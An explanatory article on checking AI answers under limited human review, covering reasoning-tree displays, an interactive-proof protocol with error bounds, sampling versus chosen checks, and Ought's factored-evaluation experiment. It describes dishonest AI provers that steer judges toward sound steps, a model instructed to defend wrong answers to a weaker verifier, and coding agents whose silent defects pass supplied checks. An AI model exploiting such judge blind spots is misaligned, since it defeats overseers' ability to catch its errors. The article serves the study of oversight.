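# Checking an AI's answer by opening only part of its reasoning tree

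## What it means to check only part of an AI's reasoning

An AI system can lay out its answer to a complicated question as a tree, with the main answer at the top, the smaller questions it depends on and their answers below, and the supporting facts or calculations below those. Someone deciding whether to accept the main answer may not have time to read the whole tree, but reading only the conclusion leaves the reasoning unchecked. They could instead read an overview and open the parts they want to examine. It is an open empirical question whether people find more mistakes this way than when they see all the reasoning or only a summary.

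The *judge* is the person who must accept or reject the AI's answer. Each *node* in the *reasoning tree* is either a claim or a question with its answer. A node with nothing beneath it is a *leaf*. To *open* a node is to reveal what lies beneath it.

Two groups of researchers arrived at this question separately. One studies how people can supervise AI systems whose arguments they could not have produced themselves. Much of its work relies on decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In 2020, the research organisation Ought asked people to judge single steps of arguments about film reviews, hoping that untrained judges could eventually spot-check complex arguments by experts. The other group works on explainable AI, the effort to make AI outputs understandable to users, and asks how much of an explanation an interface should show,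 and when.

A reasoning tree need not record what went on inside the AI. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a language model's explanation can sound plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. They ask instead whether a person can check the content of the explanation. The judge's job here is also to test an argument, whatever process produced it.

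### A grant application with one wrong leaf

Suppose a charity applies to a foundation for money, and a foundation officer asks an AI system whether the application meets the foundation's rules. The system answers yes and supports this with its answers to four subquestions, each of which it supports with answers to two more.

- **Does the application meet the rules?** Yes.
  - **Eligibility: may this applicant apply?** Yes.
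    - Is it a registered charity? Yes, with a valid number.
    - Has it operated for three years? Yes, since 2017.
  - **Costs: does the budget follow the rules?** Yes.
    - Is the total under the cap of £120,000? Yes, it is £114,000.
    - Are overheads within the 15% limit? Yes, £14,000 on direct costs of £100,000 is 14%.
  - **Deadline: did the application arrive on time?** Yes.
    - When was the deadline? 30 June.
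    - When did the application arrive? 29 June.
  - **Documents: is the file complete?** Yes.
    - Does it include audited accounts? Yes.
    - Does it include a signed budget? Yes.

That makes 13 nodes: the top-level answer, four subquestions and eight leaves. The leaf on overheads (rent, administration and other running costs that the project shares with the rest of the charity) is wrong. The foundation limits overheads to 15% of direct costs *excluding equipment*, and £40,000 of this budget is equipment. That leaves £60,000, so the £14,000 requested for overheads is about 23% of the correct base and £5,000 more than the rules permit. This error also makes the answer on costs and the yes at the top wrong. The other ten nodes are right.

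With a *summary display*, the officer sees the top-level answer and perhaps a sentence saying that the applicant is eligible, the costs are in order, and the papers arrived complete and on time. She cannot see how the system calculated the overheads. She can trust the answer, reject it on a hunch, or do the whole check herself, in which case the AI has saved her no work.

A *full display* shows her all 13 nodes at once, including the faulty line, but she still has to notice the fault. The line doesn't look wrong, because £14,000 is 14% of £100,000. If she checks the division, she will find it correct and move on. She will catch the error only if she remembers the rule about equipment or looks it up.

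A *navigable display* starts with an overview, here the top-level answer and the four subquestions with their answers, and lets the officer choose which details to open. Suppose she can open only three of the four subquestions to see the leaves beneath. If she picks at random, she has a three in four chance of opening costs, the branch with the mistake. The odds are that good because the tree is small. With forty branches, three random picks would reach the faulty one about once in thirteen tries. An officer who knows that charities often get overheads wrong will open costs first. One who opens the branches she can settle fastest (the date, the attachments and the registration number) will use up her three openings and miss the mistake. Even the officer who opens costs still has to recognise that the base is wrong.

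None of the three displays reveals an *omission*. Suppose the foundation also requires a safeguarding policy, and the AI system never checked for one. Every node on the screen could then be correct while the top-level answer is wrong. Opening more nodes does not help, and the officer will notice the omission only if she compares the subquestions with the foundation's own list of rules.

### Why the judge has a budget

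An officer with one application should probably read all thirteen nodes, since that takes only a few minutes. But if she has forty applications, or the tree has hundreds of nodes, she must work within an *inspection budget*, a limit on how much she can check. A researcher might measure this in nodes, minutes or effort.

Counting nodes alone would understate the problem, because people also make mistakes on the nodes they check. Zhang and her co-authors propose a model in which the chance that a person carries out a check correctly depends on how much effort they put in, how demanding the check is and how much they know about the subject, while fatigue limits how many checks they can make in one review. Spreading a fixed amount of effort over more checks leaves less for each. The number of checks a judge needs has to be calculated separately.

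An experiment with programmers gives some idea of how much time and expertise matter in checking an AI's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In some tasks the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning that it passed the checks supplied with the task but broke one of the requirements. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they failed, although some of that gap may be time spent repairing the defects they found. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers,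 but the direction is what one would expect.

How much effort people put into checking is also partly a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the effort of doing the task alone and the temptation to simply agree. They ran five studies with 731 participants, most of which had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI's wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check, but made no difference on easy tasks. People were also less willing to accept a wrong answer when they were paid more for correct ones. If checking the overheads means finding the foundation's rulebook and rebuilding the budget, the officer may reasonably feel that she could have assessed the application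 herself.

Fatigue is another problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company notes, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic also uses the figure to argue for replacing manual review with its own automatic system.

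### What studies measure

Researchers score judges in several ways, and the measures can move in different directions.

| Measure | What it captures | In the grant example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | The share of wrong answers that the judge rejects | The officer rejects the AI's yes |
| False acceptance | The judge accepts a wrong answer | She passes the application with its excess overheads |
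| False rejection | The judge rejects a right answer | She turns down a yes about an application that does follow the rules |
| Naming the faulty step | Whether the judge can say where the reasoning fails | She points to the overheads leaf and not, say, to the deadline |
| Time | Minutes for each answer | How long the application stays on her desk |
| Confidence | How sure the judge feels, usually on a scale of five or seven points | How sure she is of her verdict, right or wrong |

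Other papers use different names for some of these measures. Ought calls a false acceptance a "false positive" and a false rejection a "false negative". Vasconcelos and colleagues call it "overreliance" when a person follows an AI that is wrong, and "underreliance" when a person does not accept an AI that is right.

The share of errors caught means little alone, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every answer. Suppose the officer reviews 20 answers, ten of which are wrong. If she rejects nine of the wrong ones, she has caught 90% of the errors. But if she also rejects eight of the ten right ones, she has judged only 11 of the 20 answers correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. A colleague who rejects seven of the wrong answers and one right answer catches fewer errors but judges 16 of the 20 correctly.

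This happened in Ought's experiment. In one condition, the judges saw a claim about a film review but no evidence. The researchers chose the cut-off that would accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. At that cut-off, the judges' pooled verdicts rejected all 26 false claims, but also 23 of the 25 true ones. Similarly, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well students judged worked solutions to maths problems. Nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90% for telling right solutions from wrong ones. Partly to guard against guessing, the researchers also asked students to identify the faulty step, which a student who rejects everything automatically can't do reliably.

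How to balance false acceptances against false rejections depends on whom they affect. Ought cared most about avoiding false acceptances. A foundation that turns away eligible charities might weigh the two differently, or at least consider the hours its staff spend rechecking sound applications.

A confident judge stops checking, so confidence needs separate attention. In the programming experiment, participants rated how sure they were that their final code met every requirement. They missed 43 silent defects in code they had rated, and in 34 of those cases the rating was four or five out of five. Asking judges how sure they are would have exposed few of those misses.

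### The case for choice and the case against it

Some people expect a check to work better when the officer chooses which part of the tree to read. If she can read only part of it, she should read the part most likely to be wrong, and she often knows something about where that is. A person can begin with the outline of an argument, question one premise, and ask for support for one inference, with less to read at each point than the whole argument. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that this may keep a review manageable for someone with limited attention or expertise. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) describes the same trade-off in research on explanations. More detail informs people better but takes more effort to read, so some systems offer several levels of detail for users to explore as they need.

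Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, came to a similar view after watching people use a program that rated the mood of their writing. Some users found it distracting when the program coloured individual words to explain its rating, while others wanted more explanation than the colouring gave. Springer and Whittaker proposed showing only the rating at first and revealing more each time the user asks, but they left testing that design to later work.

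The argument against letting judges choose which branches to open is that they may not know where to look. Choosing beats picking at random only if judges tend to suspect the branches that contain errors. The officer who opens the three easiest branches and skips costs does worse than one who picks three at random, who would open costs three times out of four. The AI system also writes the overview from which she chooses, and a confident yes beside "costs" gives her no reason to look there. After opening several sound branches, she may feel that she has checked the whole application when she has checked only the parts that were never in doubt.

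Dissanayake and colleagues traced how this can happen. Their participants could read all of the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they checked more than was required. In 23 of those cases the extra checking was generic, either rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested something tied to the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant looked at the evidence but did not recognize what it meant.

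Finding a defect can depend on choosing the right test. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a cancelled charge would have been reasonable but would have missed the problem, while testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in this one, so the overall rate depends as much on which defects the researchers planted as on who was looking for them.

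Judges also seem to look harder just after they have seen a failure. When a silent defect came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a judge's suspicion depends heavily on recent experience, and a run of sound branches could make her less suspicious before she reaches the bad one.

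Navigable displays can also reassure people without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an interface that linked an overview of a web-browsing agent's work to the underlying details. When they spotted a wrong answer, they did so faster than with the ordinary display. But their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Many had checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

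## How many checks a judge needs: a 2026 protocol for limited human review

In a September 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues offer a way to work out how much checking is enough. They build on the *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a human judge, who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong. The model may also give a poor answer to a fair question.

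### One review, round by round

Before the review starts, the judge sets δ, the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim, and *T*, the largest number of rounds she can manage. The claim and any records it refers to must also stay fixed, so a revised answer starts a new review.

1. The AI states its claim and gives an opening argument.
2. The judge asks for a detail she can check, such as a source record or a calculation, and the AI supplies it.
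3. She carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim and the review ends.
4. If it passes, she multiplies a running evidence value, which starts at 1, by a factor larger than 1.
5. She accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%. Otherwise she goes back to step 2. If she has used all *T* rounds without reaching 1/δ, she rejects.

The judge may also ask the AI to clarify something, but that uses up a round and adds no evidence. A rejection at the end of the budget means only that she ran out of rounds before she had grounds to accept the claim, which may still be true.

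Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the judge carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and the factor in step 4 is one divided by that number. The formula counts every check she botches as a pass, which is the worst case. If a check catches half of all false claims and she never errs, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes take it to 32, more than the 20 she needs. If she gets one check in ten wrong, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.8, and she needs six passes.

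### Checking a conference schedule

A judge can learn from a passed check only if she knows how likely it was to catch a false claim, whatever the AI says. Zhang and colleagues show how to get this probability by choosing checks at random. In their example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser, acting as judge, first writes out everything that must hold: speakers and rooms are free at the times of their sessions, and sessions that overlap in time have different speakers and different rooms. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these sessions don't overlap, the check fails however well the AI argues. If at least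 one of the *J* requirements is broken, each draw catches the problem with probability at least 1/*J*.

That is a weak check when *J* is large. If a small schedule has 20 requirements, one of them broken, and the organiser makes no mistakes, each random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. She needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. If she crosses off each requirement after checking it, 19 checks bring the chance down to exactly 5%, because she misses the conflict only if it is the one left.

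Crossing off checked requirements is better if the organiser never makes mistakes. But if she misreads the times and crosses off the broken requirement, no later check can expose it, whereas drawing from the whole list each time still could. The protocol's evidence rule requires each round to have a known chance of catching the error regardless of what happened earlier, and crossing off doesn't guarantee that when the judge can make mistakes.

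Either way, she saves little or nothing over checking the whole list. Zhang and colleagues' version has ten sessions and 100 requirements. If the organiser executes 90% of checks correctly and always draws at random, she needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. With a budget of 20 rounds, she would reject every schedule, even those with no conflicts. Spot-checking is hardest when only one of many steps is wrong, as in the grant application, where one wrong leaf overturned the answer at the top.

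### The two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns false claims. If the claim is false, the probability that the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ within the *T* rounds is at most δ:

Pr(accept | false claim) ≤ δ

This holds against any AI, including a dishonest one that adapts each answer to what the judge has asked. The rounds need not be independent. But the theorem assumes that *q* and *c* are correct at every point in the review. The assumption about *c* is demanding because it must hold even when the AI gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the person checking them.

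The proof treats each check as a bet that the claim is true. When the claim is false, the odds never favour the bettor. Someone who starts with £1 and makes only such bets, without going into debt, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20. By the same result (Ville's inequality), the evidence for a false claim has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The judge can therefore stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20 without weakening the guarantee.

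Theorem 2 concerns true claims and an honest AI. Let *a* be the lowest chance that the AI gives an adequate answer in a round, and let *k* be the number of rounds that an error-free review needs to reach the threshold. Then

Pr(accept | true claim) ≥ (*a*₁*c*₁) × (*a*₂*c*₂) × … × (*a*ₖ*c*ₖ)

where the subscripts allow the numbers to differ between rounds. The assumptions are that the AI and the judge really are this reliable, that a true claim never fails a check when the AI answers adequately and the judge executes the check correctly, and that *k* is no larger than *T*. Rounds can again depend on each other.

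### Each extra check also threatens true claims

If a judge wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, a true claim passes ten checks only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). With the 59 checks needed for the schedule with 20 requirements, it passes about 5% of the time. For nine in ten conflict-free schedules to pass all 59 checks, she would have to wrongly fail fewer than about one sound step in 560.

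Proposition 2 turns this into a rule for how long a review should be. Suppose the judge commits in advance to *n* checks and accepts only if all of them pass. Let *R*(*n*) be the bound on the chance that a false claim passes them all, which is the product of the terms 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and let *C*(*n*) be the bound on the chance that a true claim does, which is the product of the terms *ac*. Let γ be the highest tolerable chance of rejecting a true claim. A length *n* is acceptable, or in the paper's term *certified*, if

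*R*(*n*) ≤ δ and *C*(*n*) ≥ 1 − γ, with *n* no larger than *T*.

Both products shrink as *n* grows, so the judge can find out whether any length works by testing the shortest review that meets the δ target. If a true claim would survive that review often enough, that length is certified, along with every longer one until *C*(*n*) drops too low or the budget runs out. Otherwise, no length is certified. The proposition assumes that the reliability of each round stays the same whatever the total length.

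The table applies the two formulas to a judge who carries out 99% of checks correctly and an AI that always answers adequately. The two right-hand columns compare a check that catches half of all false claims with one that catches a twentieth, as in the small schedule.

| Checks | True claims accepted, at least | False claims accepted, at most (each check catches half) | False claims accepted, at most (each check catches 1 in 20) |
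|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 3.3% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 60 | 55% | under 0.1% | 4.8% |

If the judge wants at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, any review length from five to ten works for the strong check, but no length works for the weak one. Extending the review only replaces one kind of mistake with the other, so fixing the problem takes a better check or a more reliable judge.

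### Choosing branches against sampling leaves

So far the judge has picked her checks at random. Choosing them herself would work better only if she chooses well often enough. A small example, not taken from the papers, shows how often that is. The top-level answer splits into two branches, each of those splits into two more, and so on for five levels, giving 32 leaves. One leaf is wrong. The judge can read ten nodes, and she always recognises a wrong leaf when she reads it.

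If she reads ten leaves at random, she finds the error 10/32 of the time, or 31%. Alternatively, she can start at the top, read both nodes at each level and follow the one that looks more suspect, which also takes ten readings. If she picks the faulty branch with probability *p* at each level, she makes all five choices correctly with probability *p*⁵. That is 59% if *p* is 0.9, 17% if *p* is 0.7, and 3% if she guesses at each level (*p* = 0.5). Following the more suspect branch beats reading random leaves only if *p* is above about 0.79.

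This slightly underestimates the chances of the judge who navigates, because it assumes she also has to guess between the last two leaves. If she can tell which leaf is wrong by reading both, she needs only four correct choices. Her chances then rise to 66% and 24%, and the break-even point falls to about 0.75.

The size of the tree also matters. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, so 20 readings at random would cover only 2% of them. A judge with *p* at 0.7 would make all ten choices correctly nearly 3% of the time, and one with *p* at 0.9 would do so 35% of the time. Judges therefore need less skill to beat random sampling in larger trees, although an average judge would still fail nearly every time.

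The calculation also assumes that every judge has the same *p*. Suppose half of them know the subject and always choose correctly, while the other half choose correctly 40% of the time. The average is still 0.7, but a randomly chosen judge finds the error in the 32-leaf tree about 51% of the time, almost entirely because of the experts. An average success rate per choice may not show that some judges should navigate and others should sample.

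Zhang and colleagues let a judge combine random checks with checks she chooses herself. In each round she makes a random check with a fixed probability λ and otherwise follows her suspicions. The AI doesn't know which kind of check she is making. If a random check catches a false claim with probability ρ, the mixed strategy has a *q* of 1 − λρ. This formula doesn't count any errors she catches through her own choices, because the guarantee has to hold even against an AI that steers her towards sound steps, and her suspicions may then not help her find errors.

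In the 100-requirement schedule, an organiser who draws at random in a fifth of the rounds needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332, about five times as many. A judge with good instincts would probably find a conflict much sooner, but someone would have to establish how good her instincts are before counting that as evidence.

### When a few wrong steps do not change the answer

Random checking works much better if a few errors can't change the top-level answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study tasks in which an AI's work depends on many human judgements, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. They call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of those judgements is wrong. If a robust computation gives a false result, more than that fraction must be wrong, so a random sample is likely to include a wrong judgement.

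In the paper's simplest protocol, the AI lists every question it would have asked a human, along with the answer it claims the human would give. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing any entry later. It then proves that these answers lead to its result, using a standard technique so the verifier doesn't have to redo the computation. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a real human those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 14%, and repeating the procedure lowers that chance.

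The number of human judgements depends on ε, not on the size of the task. If at least 10% of the steps must be wrong for the result to be false, 29 random checks bring the chance of missing every error in a false result below 5%, whether there are 300 steps or three million.

Chen and colleagues note that no protocol of this type works for every computation, a result they credit to other researchers. If the output depends on every answer, as in the grant application, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues think many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. They leave the question of which realistic tasks qualify to future work.

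Chen and colleagues' protocols also use people differently from Zhang and colleagues' protocol. In their model, human judgement defines what is correct and an algorithm does the verifying, so the model does not account for a reviewer misreading a line. An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), also aimed to use few human judgements, but it needed two AI systems arguing against each other. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

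### Five small checks against one large one

If a judge could check the entire claim in one go, she might seem to have no reason to split it up. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3 gives conditions under which splitting is better even so. They model the chance that a person executes a check correctly as

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / *r*(expertise))

where *load* is how much she has to read and keep in mind, and both *f* and *r* rise with expertise. Dividing a fixed amount of effort among several checks lowers the first term for each, but smaller checks also have a lighter load, which raises the second.

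The proposition compares *n* local checks with a single check of the whole claim, given the same total effort and tools. The local checks have the advantage if *R*(*n*) ≤ δ and *C*(*n*) ≥ 1 − γ while the single check misses at least one of the two targets. If every local check gets equal effort, it is enough for each to have a load of at most *r* × ln(*f*/τ), where τ is the reliability that each check needs:

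τ = the larger of (1 − δ^(1/*n*)) / (1 − *q*) and (1 − γ)^(1/*n*) / *a*

As *n* grows, the first expression falls because evidence against false claims accumulates, and the second rises because a true claim has to pass every round.

In the protocol's worked example, a judge checks whether an AI has multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices correctly, with targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. The single check is to redo the multiplication. The local check is a shortcut called Freivalds' check. The judge picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compares the result with the product of the AI's answer and the same list. If the AI's answer is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time.

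| Review | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

A judge who carried out the full multiplication perfectly would catch every error, but under the model she has only a 93.8% chance of doing so. Each Freivalds check misses up to half of all errors, yet five together meet the target. No other number of checks does, because four leave false acceptance at 6.5% and six push true acceptance below 90%.

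The comparison depends on loads that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration, 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each Freivalds check. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, it would also meet both targets, with false acceptance at 3.4% and true acceptance at 96.6%. The example shows that splitting can help, but it doesn't establish how often.

It also relies on an unusually good local check. A Freivalds check combines every column of the matrix, so an error anywhere has a fair chance of showing up. Opening one leaf of a reasoning tree tests only that leaf, just as drawing one requirement from a schedule tests only that requirement, so five such checks would be far too few.

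### Simulations with AI systems in both roles

Zhang and colleagues also report runs in which one language model played the prover and another the verifier, most of them from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and backed its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim that looked weakest, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers then compared the answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed with all the others.

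They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge across many subjects. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
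|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

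Two of the three pairs on GPQA Diamond separated right from wrong answers well, but they rejected a third or more of the right ones. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes for a useful estimate. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only one possible explanation. If it is correct, Haiku behaved much like a grants officer who opens the branches she finds easiest.

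*Trust but Verify* also directly tests asking for more checks. When Sedoc and colleagues told Haiku to issue at least one challenge before accepting anything on GPQA Diamond, it accepted about 13 wrong answers instead of 24, and about 116 right answers instead of 128 (counts calculated from the published percentages). The theorems predict the direction of this trade-off, but its exact size is less certain because the two papers report different results for this pair of models. In the ordinary version, Haiku accepted 77% of answers in the May paper, 84% of them correct, and 55% in the September paper, 94% of them correct.

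Zhang and colleagues then instructed the Sonnet prover to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 defences when the prover was told only to argue for a plausible wrong option, and 18 of 198 when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference could easily be chance. These results do not test the guarantees, because the theorem covers any AI and the runs tried only two scripted strategies, and because the verifier drew no random checks and kept no evidence value.

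### What nobody has measured about human judges

No humans took part in these simulations. The values of *c* in the worked examples are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues write that no one has tested whether people can reliably perform the proposed checks. The little evidence they cite is discouraging. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, different judges' verdicts on the same kind of single step varied widely.

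The problem is likely to be worse when a step calls for judgement rather than a comparison of two times. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that even after the larger question is split into parts. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far that holds for this kind of research.

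Zhang and colleagues outline an experiment that would measure some of this. One group of participants would check a claim in a single pass, another would check small pieces of evidence from a fixed, indexed set, and a third would request pieces from the same set as they go. All three would have the same total budget, including time spent deciding what to request. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether letting people request evidence themselves helps, a question the theorems leave open.

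## Ought's 2020 experiment with claim trees about film reviews

Zhang and colleagues' formulas depend on how reliably a person carries out a single check. In 2020, Ought ran an experiment that comes close to measuring this. It laid out arguments about film reviews as trees, showed each step to several people who couldn't see the other steps, and combined their verdicts, a method it calls *factored evaluation*. In debate, by contrast, a judge usually looks at the whole exchange before picking a winner.

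People wrote, attacked and judged the arguments in the experiment, which used no machine learning (Evans, 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*). Ought wanted to know when a group can do complex intellectual work if each member sees only a small part of it.

### Writing and judging the arguments

Ought used "experts" to mean people who had read the whole review. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees. Each took a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a *root claim*, the claim at the top of the tree. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that it was true or that it was false. One root claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."

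The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second expert read the same review and picked rebuttal quotes to undermine the case, for example by showing that a supporting quote meant something different in context. These rebuttals could contain only quotes, with no added explanation.

Ought used each argument in three versions:

- **Depth 0:** the root claim alone.
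- **Depth 1:** the root claim, with quotes for and against it.
- **Depth 2:** the root claim, its subclaims, the quotes supporting each subclaim, and the rebuttal quotes.

The judges had not read the review. At depth 2, some judges saw a root claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals. They had to assume that all the subclaims were true and rate how likely the root claim was, from 0% to 100%. Other judges saw a single subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and rated how likely the subclaim was given the quotes.

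### A tree about a film that China had banned

Ought published a simplified version of one of these trees. In paraphrase, it runs as follows.

- **Root claim:** The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the whole world even though China had banned the film.
  - **Subclaim 1:** The reviewer stresses the film's political statements about Chinese history.
  - **Subclaim 2:** The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
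  - **Subclaim 3:** The reviewer describes a politically charged reception.
  - **Subclaim 4:** The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The root claim is false. What the reviewer wanted people to see was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics.

This tree has five steps. Four each run from the quotes to a subclaim, and the fifth runs from the four subclaims to the root claim. Ought accepted a root claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid, and otherwise counted it as false. It calls this rule *weakest-link* semantics.

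The rule suits an argument that needs all its parts, like the one about the grant application. It is harsher on arguments whose parts overlap. In the tree about the banned film, subclaim 4 provides most of the support, so losing subclaim 2 would do little damage to the argument, but a failure at subclaim 2 would still make the whole tree fail.

### Combining the judgments

Ought collected 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. At depth 2 the 49 trees contained 207 steps, and judges made 1,552 judgments on them. Each tree averaged about four steps and 32 judgments.

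Judges disagreed, so Ought used two settings to turn several judgments of a step into one verdict. The judgments are ordered from lowest to highest, and the *percentile* determines which one counts. The 50th percentile is the median, and with only seven or eight judgments the 1st percentile is practically the lowest one. The step passes if the selected judgment exceeds the *threshold*.

For each depth, Ought searched for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping *precision*, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. *Recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and *accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct.

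| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Judgments per tree, about | 17 | 7 | 32 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, but Ought writes that it restricted the analysis to 49. The two extra trees, one with a true claim and one with a false claim, are too few to matter much.

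Depth 0 serves as a baseline because judges saw only the root claim and knew nothing about the film. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of the 51 right. Even so, the search found settings that gave perfect precision and got two more trees right than rejecting every claim would have. A search over many settings will get a few trees right by luck even when the judgments contain no information. The gain over rejecting everything was seven trees at depth 1 and nine at depth 2, so the evidence in the trees probably did help the judges, though by less than the accuracy figures suggest.

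It is less clear that the subclaims helped. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, but this took about four and a half times as many judgments. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. The setup also gave depth 2 an advantage, because judges of a root claim there could see up to 400 characters of subclaims along with the rebuttals, while judges at depth 1 saw only 200 characters of supporting quotes. Some of the extra text, though, was standard wording that gave them no information.

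### Different settings, different verdicts

Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work with a different design, but that threshold wasn't useful. The choice matters a lot because different settings respond to different patterns of disagreement. The table below applies three settings that Ought reports to two invented steps, each with four judgments.

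| Judgments of the step | 1st percentile above 29% | 25th percentile above 50% | Median above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 60%, 80%, 90% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 20%, 80%, 90%, 95% | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The judges are lukewarm about the first step overall, though none is very sceptical. Three judges are confident in the second step and one is not. Whether either step is sound depends on the film review, which the judges can't see in any of the settings.

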